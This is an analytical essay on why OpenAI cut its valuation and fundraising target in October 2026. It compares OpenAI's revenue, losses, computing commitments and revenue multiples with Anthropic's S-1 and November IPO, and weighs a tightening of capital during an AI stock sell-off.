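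It is unclear how easily OpenAI could leave these signed contracts. AIStockWire found no disclosed cancellation terms for most of their value and marks none of them as non-cancelable. This doesn't show that OpenAI can cancel, because OpenAI has no public filing that would reveal the terms, and its suppliers' filings are of limited help. Cape Fear Advisors found that the numerical thresholds for what a supplier must disclose about a customer are based on a single year or a single transaction. A supplier could therefore hold a $50 billion contract and have little to report about it until the customer starts paying.

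By AIStockWire's count, half of the $1.4 trillion has no signed contract, and that half is much less firm. Announced sums involving OpenAI have shrunk before. Nvidia signed a letter of intent in 2025 to invest up to $100 billion in the company, and Tech Times' *NVIDIA OpenAI Investment Shrinks From $100B to $30B* (2026) describes how that became a $30 billion purchase of shares. The Nvidia deal was an investment in OpenAI rather than a spending commitment by it, but it shows that a widely reported announcement may not be binding.

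OpenAI may also have some bargaining power. Nvidia, Oracle and SoftBank's data center business are counting on it for much of their future revenue, according to 鲍. If OpenAI ran short of money, a supplier might accept later payments rather than lose its largest customer. Still, an investor can't estimate that bargaining power without seeing the contracts.

OpenAI's $730.4 billion of signed contracts is thus a better measure of what it owes than the $1.4 trillion. Those contracts would still equal more than 14 years of revenue at $50 billion a year.

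### The case for buying

People who bought shares in the autumn could answer that the doubts were out of date. Revenue growth had risen from 18% in the second quarter to almost 50% in the third. The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter* attributes the rebound to demand for newer models and business products. Bloomberg also credited lower prices and AI agents that automate work. If revenue grew by almost half while prices fell, usage must have grown even faster.

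Most of the new revenue came from businesses. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said business revenue had doubled in the third quarter and made up more than half of the total, while Bloomberg put the share at about half. If business revenue doubled to $5 billion, it added $2.5 billion, or about three-quarters of OpenAI's growth. Consumer revenue would have risen by only about a fifth, from $4.2 billion to $5 billion.

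To get there, OpenAI had put more resources into Codex, its coding tool for businesses, dropped projects including a video app, and appointed Dali Rajic as chief revenue officer to win large companies. 金融界 adds, citing third-party data in *The Wall Street Journal*, that OpenAI gained some customers who were looking for a cheaper alternative to Claude. Those customers could leave just as readily if another developer undercut OpenAI.

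The consumer business gives buyers another reason for optimism. Nearly 100 million people paid for ChatGPT, or 8.5% of its weekly users, which implies almost 1.2 billion weekly users. More than a billion of them paid nothing, and OpenAI had only begun to earn money from them through advertising. Its annualized advertising revenue was $1 billion in August, about 2% of the company's total annualized revenue a month later.

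OpenAI's planned 2027 listing also counted in its favour. Its finance chief, Friar, had told staff in August not to worry if Anthropic went public first. "That's OK, we are running our own race," she said, according to *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026). A listing would give investors a chance to sell and require OpenAI to publish the audited accounts they lacked. Anyone who bought earlier risked being disappointed by those accounts, but hoped to pay less than the public would.

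Two large investors, Coatue and T. Rowe Price, took that risk. They bought shares at the $1.25 trillion valuation after the revenue correction and the report of the $278 billion shortfall, so neither development had put them off. As existing shareholders they had an extra reason to support the round, but they could also have waited for a lower price. The size of their purchases is unknown.

Whether $1.25 trillion was a good price depends mostly on the revenue forecast. Suppose OpenAI reaches $350 billion of revenue in 2030 and the stock market values it at eight times that, or $2.8 trillion. Suppose it also sells new shares at the autumn price to raise $156 billion, the part of the shortfall that the March commitments don't cover. The autumn buyers would then roughly double their money. If revenue reached only half the forecast, they would at best break even, and OpenAI would probably need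 more cash than planned. A multiple of four instead of eight would halve the value of their shares in both cases.

OpenAI's growth was disputed again in December. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (*Fortune*, 2026) cited a *Wall Street Journal* report that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, roughly the same as two months earlier. OpenAI replied that it was "rapidly growing".

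Both statements can be true, because they may refer to different periods. If OpenAI's revenue stayed at $50 billion a year from October to December, the company would take in $12.5 billion that quarter, 25% more than in the third, even though monthly revenue had stopped rising in September. Its revenue for 2026 would be about $35 billion, close to its forecast of $36 billion. The forecasts for later years would be much harder to meet if revenue stopped rising. The report came too late to explain the cut in October, but it gave investors who were still deciding in December a new reason to wait.

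## The view that Anthropic's figures made OpenAI look expensive

Shares in a company with heavy losses can still be worth buying if the price is low enough. Investors usually judge a price by comparing it with that of a similar company, and before October 2026 no company close to OpenAI in size and business had published full accounts. According to this view, Anthropic's figures provided that comparison and made OpenAI look expensive. Anthropic had more revenue and was close to breaking even, while OpenAI lost more than a dollar for every dollar of revenue and still wanted a higher revenue multiple. Investors who compared the two would ask OpenAI for a lower price, or buy Anthropic instead.

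### How one company's accounts can change another's price

Suppose the stock market values a software company at $200 billion, or 20 times its yearly revenue of $10 billion. A private competitor with $5 billion of revenue and similar growth and costs wants to sell shares at a valuation of $150 billion, or 30 times revenue. An investor who applies the listed company's multiple will value the competitor at only $100 billion, even if its business is as good as before, because the listed company's shares offer the same kind of revenue at a lower price.

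A company's accounts can have a similar effect before it has a share price. In *OpenAI*, a research note for the data company PitchBook, Rolfes (2026) puts OpenAI's 2025 operating loss at nearly $21 billion on revenue of $13.1 billion, or about $1.60 for each dollar of revenue. Anthropic's operating loss in the first half of 2026 was about 4 cents per dollar of revenue, so losses on OpenAI's scale began to look like a problem specific to OpenAI rather than something every frontier developer had to accept while it grew.

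PitchBook predicted in June that Anthropic's filing "reprices the sector, not just Anthropic". It expected investors to price OpenAI's shares against Anthropic's gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of providing the service. In July, Rolfes calculated that investors were paying 34.1 times annualized revenue for OpenAI and 20.5 times for Anthropic. The difference, 13.6 times OpenAI's revenue of about $25 billion, came to $340 billion, or 40% of its $852 billion valuation. He argued that the market would test that premium every day once Anthropic's shares traded.

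The same accounts could also help OpenAI. A year earlier, Anthropic had lost $1.84 for each dollar of revenue, a higher ratio than OpenAI's in 2025, so the S-1 showed that a frontier developer can go from heavy losses to near break-even in twelve months. Rolfes himself saw another advantage for OpenAI, telling Reuters after Anthropic's confidential filing that Anthropic had volunteered to "absorb all the disclosure risk first", according to TechFinitive's *Anthropic’s IPO is a milestone for AI*. OpenAI could watch how investors reacted before it committed to a price, but it gave up much of that advantage by trying to sell shares in October, before Anthropic's had a market price.

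### What investors said, and when

Some investors had compared the two companies long before the S-1. In April, an investor in both told the *Financial Times* that OpenAI's March price made sense only if the company could list at $1.2 trillion or more. Anthropic, then valued at $380 billion, looked like the bargain, according to *Anthropic’s rise is giving some OpenAI investors second thoughts*. Roy Luo of Iconiq Capital, which had invested more than $1 billion in Anthropic and less in OpenAI, expected the leading company to "win disproportionately" and added, "We picked." Tech & Business reports his remarks and the reply from OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, that the $122 billion round showed investors' continued confidence. By June, demand on the secondary market was lower for OpenAI's shares than for Anthropic's, according to Fortune (2026).

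The best evidence about the S-1 itself comes from a Reuters report published about a week before it. One source said OpenAI wanted to finish raising money before Anthropic's disclosures gave investors a clearer view of its competitor and invited comparisons. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Rushes To Close $30 Billion Funding Round Ahead Of Anthropic's IPO*, which summarizes the report, adds that such comparisons could lead investors to press Friar on revenue growth. Edward Best, a capital markets lawyer with no role in the deal, also thought OpenAI might prefer to set its valuation without a competitor's as a benchmark. If OpenAI did plan to finish first, it failed, because the S-1 came out four days before its October 30 deadline and investors who waited until then could read it before committing.

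That report shows what OpenAI feared but not how investors acted. Two days after the filing, Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI* that Anthropic, once the Pepsi to OpenAI's Coke, had become the Coke "for now". He was describing the companies' standing and did not discuss OpenAI's share price. When OpenAI cut its target, journalists blamed falling AI stocks, as Dina reports, and quoted no investor who had reduced a commitment because of the S-1.

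Investors made the sharpest comparisons after Anthropic's November listing. "The biggest loser from Anthropic's IPO is OpenAI," an investor in both companies told the *Financial Times* for its December 1 report, which Landymore summarizes. The investor may have meant that the listing showed OpenAI was overpriced, or that the listing used up money OpenAI needed. The newspaper stressed the price and, according to Faisal, reported that Anthropic's listing at $1.5 trillion, well below the $2 trillion first expected, made a similar valuation harder for OpenAI to defend.

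Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI lowers funding target to $20 billion amid doubts over valuation*, reports that some investors thought the two companies should not be valued in the same way because OpenAI's operating loss in one quarter exceeded Anthropic's total operating losses since its founding. This is true only of operating losses, because Anthropic's fair-value losses were far larger. Pritchard (2026), in *OpenAI Struggles to Close Its $20 Billion Round*, writes that Anthropic's listing lets investors check OpenAI's price. Pejic (2026), in *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race*, asks why anyone would choose OpenAI without "a very heavy discount".

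The *Financial Times*, quoted in The News International's *OpenAI's struggles come to the surface* (2026), was more cautious. The newspaper wrote that it was too soon to say OpenAI had missed its chance to lead the industry, because the two companies had only recently changed places.

### The two companies side by side

The table compares the information available outside the companies on October 30 with what was available in early December. Investors in OpenAI's round may have seen more. Each multiple is the valuation divided by four times the latest quarter's revenue.

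| | Anthropic, October 30 | OpenAI, October 30 | Anthropic, December | OpenAI, December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest quarterly revenue | $16.8 billion | $6.7 billion | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 45% | 18% | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Operating result | −$0.7 billion (first half of 2026) | About −$21 billion (2025) | −$0.6 billion (third quarter) | −$13.5 billion (third quarter) |
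| Cash flow | +$3.9 billion from operations (first half) | −$278 billion (forecast, 2026–2030) | +$2.6 billion from operations (third quarter) | About −$45 billion (forecast, 2026) |
| Computing commitments | $475 billion to $800 billion (estimates) | About $1.4 trillion (partly unsigned) | $900.9 billion | $730.4 billion (signed) |
| Valuation | $1.5 trillion to $2 trillion (expected) | $1.25 trillion | $1.5 trillion (IPO price) | $1.25 trillion |
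| Revenue multiple | 22 to 30 | 47 | 22 | 31 |

The forecast of $45 billion comes from The Information, in a report relayed on the same site as Faisal's article.

On October 30, OpenAI looked worse than Anthropic on almost every measure, partly because its third-quarter results were not yet public. It had told investors that its annualized revenue had reached $50 billion, which lowers its revenue multiple from 47 to 25, but they had to trust that figure three weeks after the $70 billion correction.

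In the third-quarter results, OpenAI no longer trailed Anthropic in growth, but it still had much larger losses. OpenAI lost $1.35 on operations for each dollar of revenue, while Anthropic lost about 3 cents. Pejic notes that OpenAI's operating loss was 24 times as large ($13.5 billion divided by $567 million). The difference of about $13 billion in one quarter is a better measure of how much worse OpenAI did, because the ratio is inflated by Anthropic's loss being close to zero.

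OpenAI's multiple depends heavily on which revenue figure an investor uses:

- Third-quarter revenue of $10 billion is $40 billion a year, and $1.25 trillion ÷ $40 billion = 31.
- On annualized revenue of $50 billion at the end of September, the multiple is 25.
- On the $70 billion that circulated in September, it is 18.

Anthropic's third-quarter revenue of $16.956 billion comes to $67.8 billion annualized, so its IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion was 22 times annualized revenue. At the same multiple, OpenAI would be worth about $885 billion based on its third-quarter revenue, hardly more than in March. It would be worth $1.1 trillion on annual revenue of $50 billion and $1.55 trillion on $70 billion. An investor who still believed the $70 billion figure would have found OpenAI's price low.

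The $50 billion figure is arguably the fairest to OpenAI. The company told the *Financial Times* that its annualized revenue grew by more than 70% between July and September, so an average for those months understates its revenue at the end of the quarter. But Anthropic's revenue was rising too. If it grew at a steady monthly rate through the summer, its September revenue was about $77 billion a year and its multiple about 20. On those September figures, OpenAI was still about a quarter more expensive.

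A share price is also an unstable measure. Anthropic sold its shares at $83, according to Singh in *Anthropic*. Blakeley (2026) reports in *Heads they win. Tails you lose* that they closed at $97 on the first day and had fallen to around $85 by November 21. On December 1 they passed $110, up from about $82 a week earlier. Pejic attributes the rise to Anthropic's inclusion in a stock index and to news about its models' work on encryption. At $110, Anthropic was worth almost $2 trillion, or 29 times its third-quarter revenue. OpenAI's multiple of 31 no longer looked high in comparison, although neither company's accounts had changed. The *Financial Times* published its report before the New York market opened that day, so the investors it quoted had not seen this price.

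### How gross and net revenue change the ranking

Anthropic reports partner sales gross. It records the partners' share as a sales and marketing cost, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. OpenAI reports some partner sales net and has accused Anthropic of overstating its revenue. Estimates of how much to adjust the figures for a fair comparison differ widely.

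A source familiar with Anthropic's finances said net reporting would lower its revenue by 6% to 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). In July, Rolfes calculated the effect of a 30% reduction, which raised Anthropic's revenue multiple from 20.5 to 29, close to OpenAI's 34. He concluded that most of the apparent gap came from accounting.

The S-1 makes 30% very unlikely. Anthropic spent $3.17 billion, or 19% of its revenue, on sales, marketing and partnerships in the first half of 2026. If the partners' share is part of that cost, it can't be more than 19%, and even that would leave nothing for Anthropic's own sales staff and advertising. The lower estimate of a 6% to 10% reduction fits better. Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through the cloud marketplaces, so a reduction of that size means the partners kept roughly an eighth to a fifth of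 those sales.

The next table shows the multiples on each basis, with OpenAI valued at $1.25 trillion and Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. The estimate of OpenAI's third-quarter gross revenue uses the ratio between the two September figures, $70 billion to $50 billion.

| Revenue, annualized | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter, as each company reports it | 31 | 22 |
| Third quarter, both net, with Anthropic 6–10% lower | 31 | 24–25 |
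| Third quarter, both net, with Anthropic 30% lower | 31 | 32 |
| Third quarter, both gross | 22 | 22 |
| September, both gross | 18 | About 20 |

OpenAI is clearly more expensive if both companies count net revenue and doing so lowers Anthropic's figure by 6% to 10%. If both count gross revenue, the difference disappears or reverses. The results differ because partners seem to keep about 29% of OpenAI's gross revenue, a far larger share than they keep of Anthropic's.

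Net revenue is the better basis for valuing shares, since the money a partner keeps doesn't go to the company's shareholders. The view holds up on that basis, but a partner that runs OpenAI's models on its own machines also pays for the computing. Each dollar OpenAI receives from such a sale would therefore cost it very little to earn, and could be worth more than a dollar of ordinary revenue.

### What large investors already had

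Anthropic's finance chief, Krishna Rao, and other executives briefed major investors on the latest results in mid-October and tried to calm their concerns about slowing growth, according to The Information's *How Anthropic Upstaged OpenAI on Road to Blockbuster IPO*. OpenAI met sovereign wealth funds and long-only funds (which buy shares but don't bet on falls) the same week, Free Press Journal reports. A fund that attended both meetings could compare the two companies then, using a more recent quarter than the S-1 covered. OpenAI cut its valuation from $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion the following week, before Anthropic's S-1 became public on October 26.

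This weakens the claim that the S-1 made OpenAI look expensive, but not the broader claim that Anthropic's figures did. After Anthropic's briefing, some investors argued for valuing Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, 25% less than the $2 trillion it wanted. OpenAI lowered its own price by 11%, so its price went from 70% of the valuation Anthropic wanted to 83% of the one those investors proposed. An investor who wanted to keep the ratio at 70% would have offered OpenAI a valuation of about $1.05 trillion.

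For these funds, the S-1 mainly added detail on costs and contracts. It was more informative for the wealthy individuals and family offices OpenAI hoped to attract, who had seen neither company's private figures, but those investors were never likely to supply most of the money.

OpenAI's high price relative to Anthropic can't by itself explain why it struggled to raise $20 billion in October, because its premium was much larger in the spring, when it had just raised $122 billion. At that time, Anthropic's $380 billion valuation was less than 13 times its annualized revenue of $30 billion, while OpenAI's was about 35 times its own. Investors must have since become less willing to pay a premium, or had less money to spend. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank also had business reasons to buy in March that an ordinary fund did not share.

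### Different customers

Comparing the two companies by revenue multiple assumes that every dollar of revenue is equally promising. That is doubtful here, because Anthropic earns most of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI earns about half from consumers. Pejic considers OpenAI's early focus on consumers a mistake. He puts Anthropic's share of business spending on direct access to AI models at 55%, close to double OpenAI's. The figure comes from Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, and excludes AI that Google sells as part of its office software and cloud services.

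Buyers of OpenAI's shares were paying partly for revenue it might later earn from users who don't yet pay. Its annualized revenue of $50 billion is about $42 for each of its 1.2 billion weekly users, or about $21 excluding the half that comes from businesses. If advertising added $20 per user, OpenAI would gain $24 billion a year, and at the same valuation its revenue multiple would fall from 25 to 17. Anthropic has no comparable audience, so an investor who expects this advertising revenue can reasonably pay more for a dollar of OpenAI's current revenue than for a dollar of Anthropic's.

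OpenAI told investors to expect revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times the $35 billion forecast for 2026. Its valuation was only 12 times the 2027 figure. To reach the same multiple at its IPO price, Anthropic would need $126 billion of revenue, less than twice what it was already earning, while OpenAI would need more than two and a half times its third-quarter rate.

Rolfes attributed OpenAI's weakness to the same problem, its difficulty in turning a huge audience into revenue. Competition could make that harder. Pejic pointed out that Google can offer AI to consumers through its search engine and smartphones, and can fund it with money from its other businesses. OpenAI's users justify a higher multiple only if they stay and OpenAI finds a way to make money from them.

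### Whether Anthropic's commitments counted against both

The comparison might also have made investors wary of both companies. If even Anthropic needed years of rapid growth to pay for its computing, OpenAI's plans could look riskier too. PitchBook had warned in June that bad news in either company's prospectus would immediately affect how investors saw other companies.

By this reasoning, OpenAI would be in more trouble. Its $730.4 billion of signed contracts equals about 18 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate, while Anthropic's $900.9 billion equals about 13 years. Anthropic's operations also produced cash that could go towards the payments, whereas OpenAI would have to borrow or sell more shares.

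Still, a general loss of confidence would have made investors want lower prices for both companies, which would not mean that OpenAI looked expensive next to Anthropic. Anthropic's buyers in November paid more than the company first asked, even though it had published the full $900.9 billion total of its commitments. *Anthropic’s IPO and the Danger to All of Us* (Blakeley, 2026) gives the marketed price range as about $70 to $78 a share. Anthropic sold the shares at $83, while OpenAI was still looking for buyers at a price it had already cut.

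## The view that investors had less money to commit

According to this view, investors accepted OpenAI's price in late October but did not buy its shares because they wanted to use the money elsewhere. Anthropic's S-1 mattered because it announced a huge competing share sale in a week when AI shares were falling. Investors learned little new about OpenAI, but they had less to spend on AI and a good reason to save what they had.

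The *Financial Times* report on the lower target partly supports this view, since its sources linked the smaller commitments to falling AI stocks. The view also explains how large funds that met both companies in mid-October could change their minds two weeks later, even though neither business had changed much.

### A competing sale to the same investors

According to the Reuters report that Dina cites, OpenAI wanted to finish first because the two companies draw on similar investors. The 12 financial firms that had already invested in both include MGX, Coatue and T. Rowe Price, three of the four investors that news reports place in OpenAI's first close.

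But those three firms did buy OpenAI's shares, even though they could expect to be offered Anthropic's within weeks. They may have bought less than planned. No report names the investors who cut their commitments, so it is impossible to check whether they were saving money for Anthropic. The closest example is BlackRock, which talked to OpenAI about the round but is missing from the later lists of participants. Ma (2026), in *The AI boom is facing another supply crunch*, reports that BlackRock's chief executive, Larry Fink, called the competition for capital the fiercest of his career. It is unclear whether that is why BlackRock stayed out.

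Investors had expected Anthropic's share sale since June, so the new information was the timing. The road show could start just 11 days after OpenAI's deadline, so a fund still deciding about OpenAI now knew it might have to choose between the two almost at once.

Meta and other large companies were raising money at about the same time as Anthropic and OpenAI. On the day Anthropic published its S-1, Meta launched a sale of about $35 billion of common and preferred shares, more than OpenAI had hoped to raise in its whole round. *Meta eyes record $95 billion equity raise to fund AI expansion*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, also says that Meta planned to sell up to $60 billion more in 2027.

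| Company | Billions of dollars | Form |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX | 40 | Financing for leased AI chips and servers |
| Meta | 35 | Common and preferred shares |
| Microsoft | 25 | Debt |
| Oracle | 20 | Shares and bonds |
| **Total** | **120** | |

These four deals came to four times OpenAI's original target, although much of the money was debt, which comes largely from different investors.

Meta had described the competition in a securities filing on October 21, five days before the S-1. *Meta's forecasts show it must raise hundreds of billions* (Rijo, 2026) quotes a committee of Meta's board that wanted to raise money "before competitors saturate various funding options". The committee wrote that fundraising by Alphabet, SpaceX, Anthropic and OpenAI had made capital harder to raise. This is unusually direct evidence because it comes from a company competing for the same money and predates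 OpenAI's cut. But the committee was also defending a new class of non-voting shares that would let Meta raise money without weakening Mark Zuckerberg's control, and a shortage of capital made those shares easier to justify.

### Why a fund might save its cash for a listed share

Many funds limit how much they hold in one industry. Suppose a fund manages $10 billion and limits its AI holdings to 20% of that, or $2 billion. It already owns $1.8 billion of AI shares, so it can buy $200 million more. OpenAI wants an answer by October 30, and Anthropic will probably sell shares in November. The fund would be willing to buy $200 million of either company's shares, but it can't buy that much of both.

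The fund could sell Anthropic's shares on any trading day, but OpenAI's might be hard to sell until the company lists in 2027. If the fund's clients withdrew $1 billion and it paid them by selling other holdings, it would have $9 billion left and an AI limit of $1.8 billion, so it would have to sell $200 million of AI shares. It might sell Anthropic's shares in a day, but if it held OpenAI's instead, it would have to find a private buyer, probably at a discount, or sell other AI shares that it would rather keep. The fund might therefore save its $200 million for Anthropic even if it expected both companies to do equally well.

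US law also bars mutual funds from buying an asset that is hard to sell if such assets would then make up more than 15% of the fund.

A limit on AI holdings fits less well with the other half of the view, the falling market. If the fund's AI shares lost 10% of their value and nothing else changed, they would be worth $1.62 billion. The limit would drop to $1.96 billion, so the fund could now buy about $340 million of AI shares instead of $200 million. A fall in AI shares reduces the room under such a limit only if the fund's other holdings fall even further. Other stocks mostly held up on October 30. Associated Press' *The sell-off for tech stocks deepens* (2026) reported that afternoon that nearly as many stocks in the S&P 500 had risen as fallen. If the market made investors cut their commitments, it probably did so by making them more cautious about AI, not by bringing them closer to their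 limits.

### The October fall

AI shares fell for much of October. The table lists the main declines, including those of the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies.

| Date in October 2026 | Shares | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Five days to about October 14 | Chip companies | −7.6% |
| October 14 | CoreWeave, which rents out computing capacity | More than −15% |
| October 29 | Alphabet | About −12% |
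| October 30 | Nasdaq Composite | −2.9% |
| October 30 | Intel | −28.6% |
| October 30 | AMD | −10.9% |
| October 30 | Nvidia | −4.2% |

Alphabet had its worst day on record and lost about $500 billion in market value, equal to 40% of the valuation OpenAI sought. By the close on October 30, the Nasdaq was 7.8% below its October 6 record.

Most of that decline came before Anthropic published its S-1. Kiplinger's *Nasdaq Falls Another 747 Points as Intel Is Way Outside* reports that the index lost 2% over the week of the filing, so it must have been about 6% below its record when the week began. The index was still slightly up for the week on Thursday evening, despite Alphabet's sharp fall, so the week's entire loss came on Friday.

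This timing fits the market explanation poorly. On October 22, after most of the Nasdaq's decline, people familiar with OpenAI's round still thought it was close to raising up to $30 billion. Friday's fall came on the day of the deadline, too late to affect investors who had already decided. Alphabet's fall on Thursday is more likely to have mattered, because Alphabet is one of the largest AI companies and investors still had a day to change their minds.

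### What worried investors about data centers

Investors doubted that spending on data centers would be profitable. Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capital investment in the third quarter, while its operations generated $42.3 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Alphabet Shares Slide Nearly 13% as Capital Spending Outpaces Cash Flow* (2026). Amazon's free cash flow over the previous 12 months was minus $42.4 billion, and Meta had its first quarter of negative free cash flow in more than a decade. These companies used to fund their investments from profits, but they now needed outside money and so competed with OpenAI for it.

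The gap was likely to grow. *市场终于发现，AI最大的瓶颈不是电，不是芯片，而是钱* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial site 华尔街见闻, reports a Goldman Sachs estimate that the largest cloud companies would spend $1.2 trillion on capital investments in 2027 and generate $1.1 trillion in cash from operations. Goldman expected them to borrow more than $400 billion, at least 35% of what they would spend. That is much more than the $100 billion difference, presumably because they also use cash for things such as dividends and share buybacks.

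It was also uncertain whether customers would pay enough. Ma cites a forecast by the research firm Gartner that data center owners will need $8.5 trillion of revenue by the end of the decade to justify their investments, but that AI will bring in at most $3.6 trillion. In October, demand was still growing quickly, and Alphabet's cloud revenue had more than doubled in a year. Alphabet's shares still fell, partly because its advertising revenue was lower than investors expected.

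KSL's *Wall Street drops to its worst day since June* quotes the portfolio manager Joe Tigay, who thought investors had bought AI shares on "hopes and dreams" and now wanted to see results. OpenAI could show them fast growth but no profit.

Some of the falls had little to do with data centers. Intel's shares dropped because its profit forecast disappointed investors and the personal computer market was weak. A theft of more than $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance unsettled markets on the same day.

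Worries about AI spending applied to OpenAI as much as to Alphabet or Amazon, so it is hard to separate the effect of the falling market from that of doubts about OpenAI's finances. An investor who sold Alphabet because it was spending more than it earned would have had the same objection to OpenAI, and would have described a decision not to invest in OpenAI as a response to the market.

### How falling share prices affect a private round

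The price in a private funding round stays fixed from day to day while the prices of the alternatives change. Suppose an investor thought on Wednesday, October 28, that OpenAI at $1.25 trillion was as good a purchase as Alphabet. On Thursday, Alphabet's share price fell 12%. OpenAI would have had to lower its valuation to about $1.1 trillion to remain equally attractive to that investor.

OpenAI, which had lowered its valuation a week earlier, kept its price and accepted less money. Changing the price again would have meant reopening the terms with everyone who had already agreed. Investors who had expressed interest but signed nothing could drop out or promise less, and they lost nothing by waiting until the deadline to see where the market went. A fixed price in a falling market therefore tends to reduce how much a company raises.

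Lower share prices also reduce what investors expect to receive when they sell, which for OpenAI's buyers probably meant after the planned 2027 listing.

Higher interest rates also reduce what investors will pay for shares. An investor who expects a share to be worth $100 in five years and wants a return of 10% a year can pay at most $62 for it now. If safer investments begin to pay more and the investor wants 12%, that limit falls to $57. The yield on 10-year US government bonds rose above 5.3% in October but had fallen back to 4.9% by October 30 because investors were buying bonds for safety, so this pressure on share prices was easing when OpenAI cut its target.

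### Whether the strain went beyond shares

*The Wall Street Journal* reported OpenAI's shortfall in an article about a shortage of cheap money for building AI infrastructure. Companies that are short of cheap money can usually still raise some by paying higher interest on debt or selling shares at a lower price.

Borrowing had become more expensive. Blakeley (2026) reports in *The AI boom is running out of credit* that the safest data center bonds yielded less than 5% at the start of the year and nearly 7% by November. Weaker borrowers had to pay far more. In mid-October, CoreWeave's bonds traded below 80% of face value, yielding more than 15%. The analyst Gil Luria pointed out that borrowing at 9% to earn 5% destroys value however large the company becomes, and that CoreWeave could no longer borrow even at 9%.

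Some lenders were also approaching limits like the one in the fund example. A senior banker at a large European bank told Bloomberg in the last week of October that the bank had nearly reached the most it could lend to the technology sector. On October 30, the rating agency S&P Global lowered its outlook on Meta's credit from stable to negative. *The AI boom’s next bottleneck is money, not chips* (Hoffman, 2026) described lenders' growing fear and exasperation on October 15, 11 days before Anthropic's S-1, so the filing can't have caused that strain.

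Expensive debt would affect OpenAI even though it was selling shares, because its suppliers borrow to build data centers. If a supplier borrows $10 billion, an increase in the interest rate from 5% to 7% costs it another $200 million a year, which it will try to add to the rent it charges OpenAI. A supplier that can't borrow at all may ask OpenAI to pay in advance. In both cases, OpenAI would need more money from shareholders than it had planned.

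A month after OpenAI's cut, the Bank of England expected the largest cloud companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice the previous year's total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). The companies' debts and other commitments exceeded $4 trillion, and the bank expected financing needs to rise further in 2027, with greater use of public and private share sales.

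The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) warned that this financing was increasingly "complex, circular and opaque", which could help trouble in one market spread to others. It suggested that AI companies' demand for capital might be pushing up real interest rates (rates after inflation) worldwide, but also attributed higher borrowing costs to energy prices and government debt. However, it found that stress had so far spread little between markets.

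The bank's figures support the claim that money had become more expensive, but not that it had run out. Lenders more than doubled their purchases of these bonds, which still made up only about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. Bank of America's analysts likewise thought in late October that such companies, and projects guaranteed by their suppliers, could still raise ample capital. Ma concludes that investors might become more selective and finance only strong borrowers.

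If investors were choosing between AI companies, a shortage of money can explain why some would have to go without, but not why OpenAI was one of them. Investors also needed a reason to rank it lower, such as its losses, its price or the difficulty of selling its shares. Blakeley similarly argues that investors will find money for a company if they believe in its future profits, so funding for the whole industry depends on how much they are willing to bet on AI.

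### The money that went to Anthropic

The main objection to this view is that investors found tens of billions of dollars for Anthropic only weeks after OpenAI's deadline, even though borrowing costs were still high and AI shares were swinging sharply in November. If money for AI had been as scarce as this view implies, Anthropic should have struggled too.

Defenders of the view can reply that investors had this money in October but had already reserved it for Anthropic's listing. A fund that had set aside $200 million, for example, would have told OpenAI it had nothing to invest, then bought Anthropic's shares in November. The sums make this plausible. OpenAI's first close was about $19 billion short of its original target, or about $1.6 billion for each of the 12 financial firms that had invested in both companies. Several of these firms manage hundreds of billions of dollars or more and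 could easily have held back $1.6 billion for a very large listing.

However, this reply changes the claim to one that the funds had money and preferred to spend it on Anthropic. If they preferred Anthropic for its lower losses or better price, the explanation is again the comparison between the two companies. A shortage of money is a separate explanation only if the funds would have chosen Anthropic over an equally attractive OpenAI because Anthropic was about to list and OpenAI was not.

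The success of Anthropic's sale is also weaker evidence for either side than it seems, because a public offering can attract individuals and funds that cannot or will not buy shares in private companies. Their money was not available to OpenAI in October, so it doesn't show that OpenAI's potential investors had cash to spare or were saving it for Anthropic.

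## Testing the three views

OpenAI lowered its price four days before Anthropic published its S-1 and cut its fundraising target four days after. Less than three weeks later, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in a falling market. Each of the three explanations fits some of these events better than the rest. They differ on when investors became reluctant, whether investors also avoided Anthropic, and how much one company's listing normally hurts its competitors.

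### Whether the doubts came before the filing

Some investors were unhappy with OpenAI's terms before Anthropic filed its S-1, so the filing could not have caused their initial reluctance. On October 23, *OpenAI cuts valuation by $150bn to $1.25tn after investor pushback* (Young, 2026) relayed the *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had lowered its target valuation while AI shares were selling off. On October 25, the day before the filing, Dina still gave the size of the round as up to $30 billion.

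Doubts about OpenAI's finances explain the lower price well, because the company's revenue correction had become public two weeks earlier. They explain the lower target less well, because no important news about its finances came out between October 22 and October 30. The best explanation for the lower target is that the deadline made interested investors decide how much to commit. An investor could say it would like $500 million of shares, without promising anything, and then sign for $200 million at the deadline. In that case, OpenAI would have learned how much of the interest was real without any investor changing its mind that week.

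The comparison with Anthropic could also have lowered the price before October 26, because investors had known some of Anthropic's figures for months. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic confidentially files for IPO amid rapid growth* noted on June 1 that sources had told CNBC in May that Anthropic would make a profit in the second quarter if its revenue exceeded $10.9 billion. Anthropic had just announced annualized revenue that implied more than that. The S-1 later gave second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion and an operating profit. Anyone who believed the leak therefore knew almost five months before October 26 that OpenAI's closest competitor could grow very fast without heavy operating losses. Large investors also got third-quarter figures at Anthropic's meeting on October 14.

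But the more investors knew before October 26, the less the S-1 can explain the cut in the target, unless some investment committees were waiting for detailed accounts they could check.

A shortage of money fits both cuts fairly well, since AI shares were falling when OpenAI lowered its price and fell again on the last two days before the deadline.

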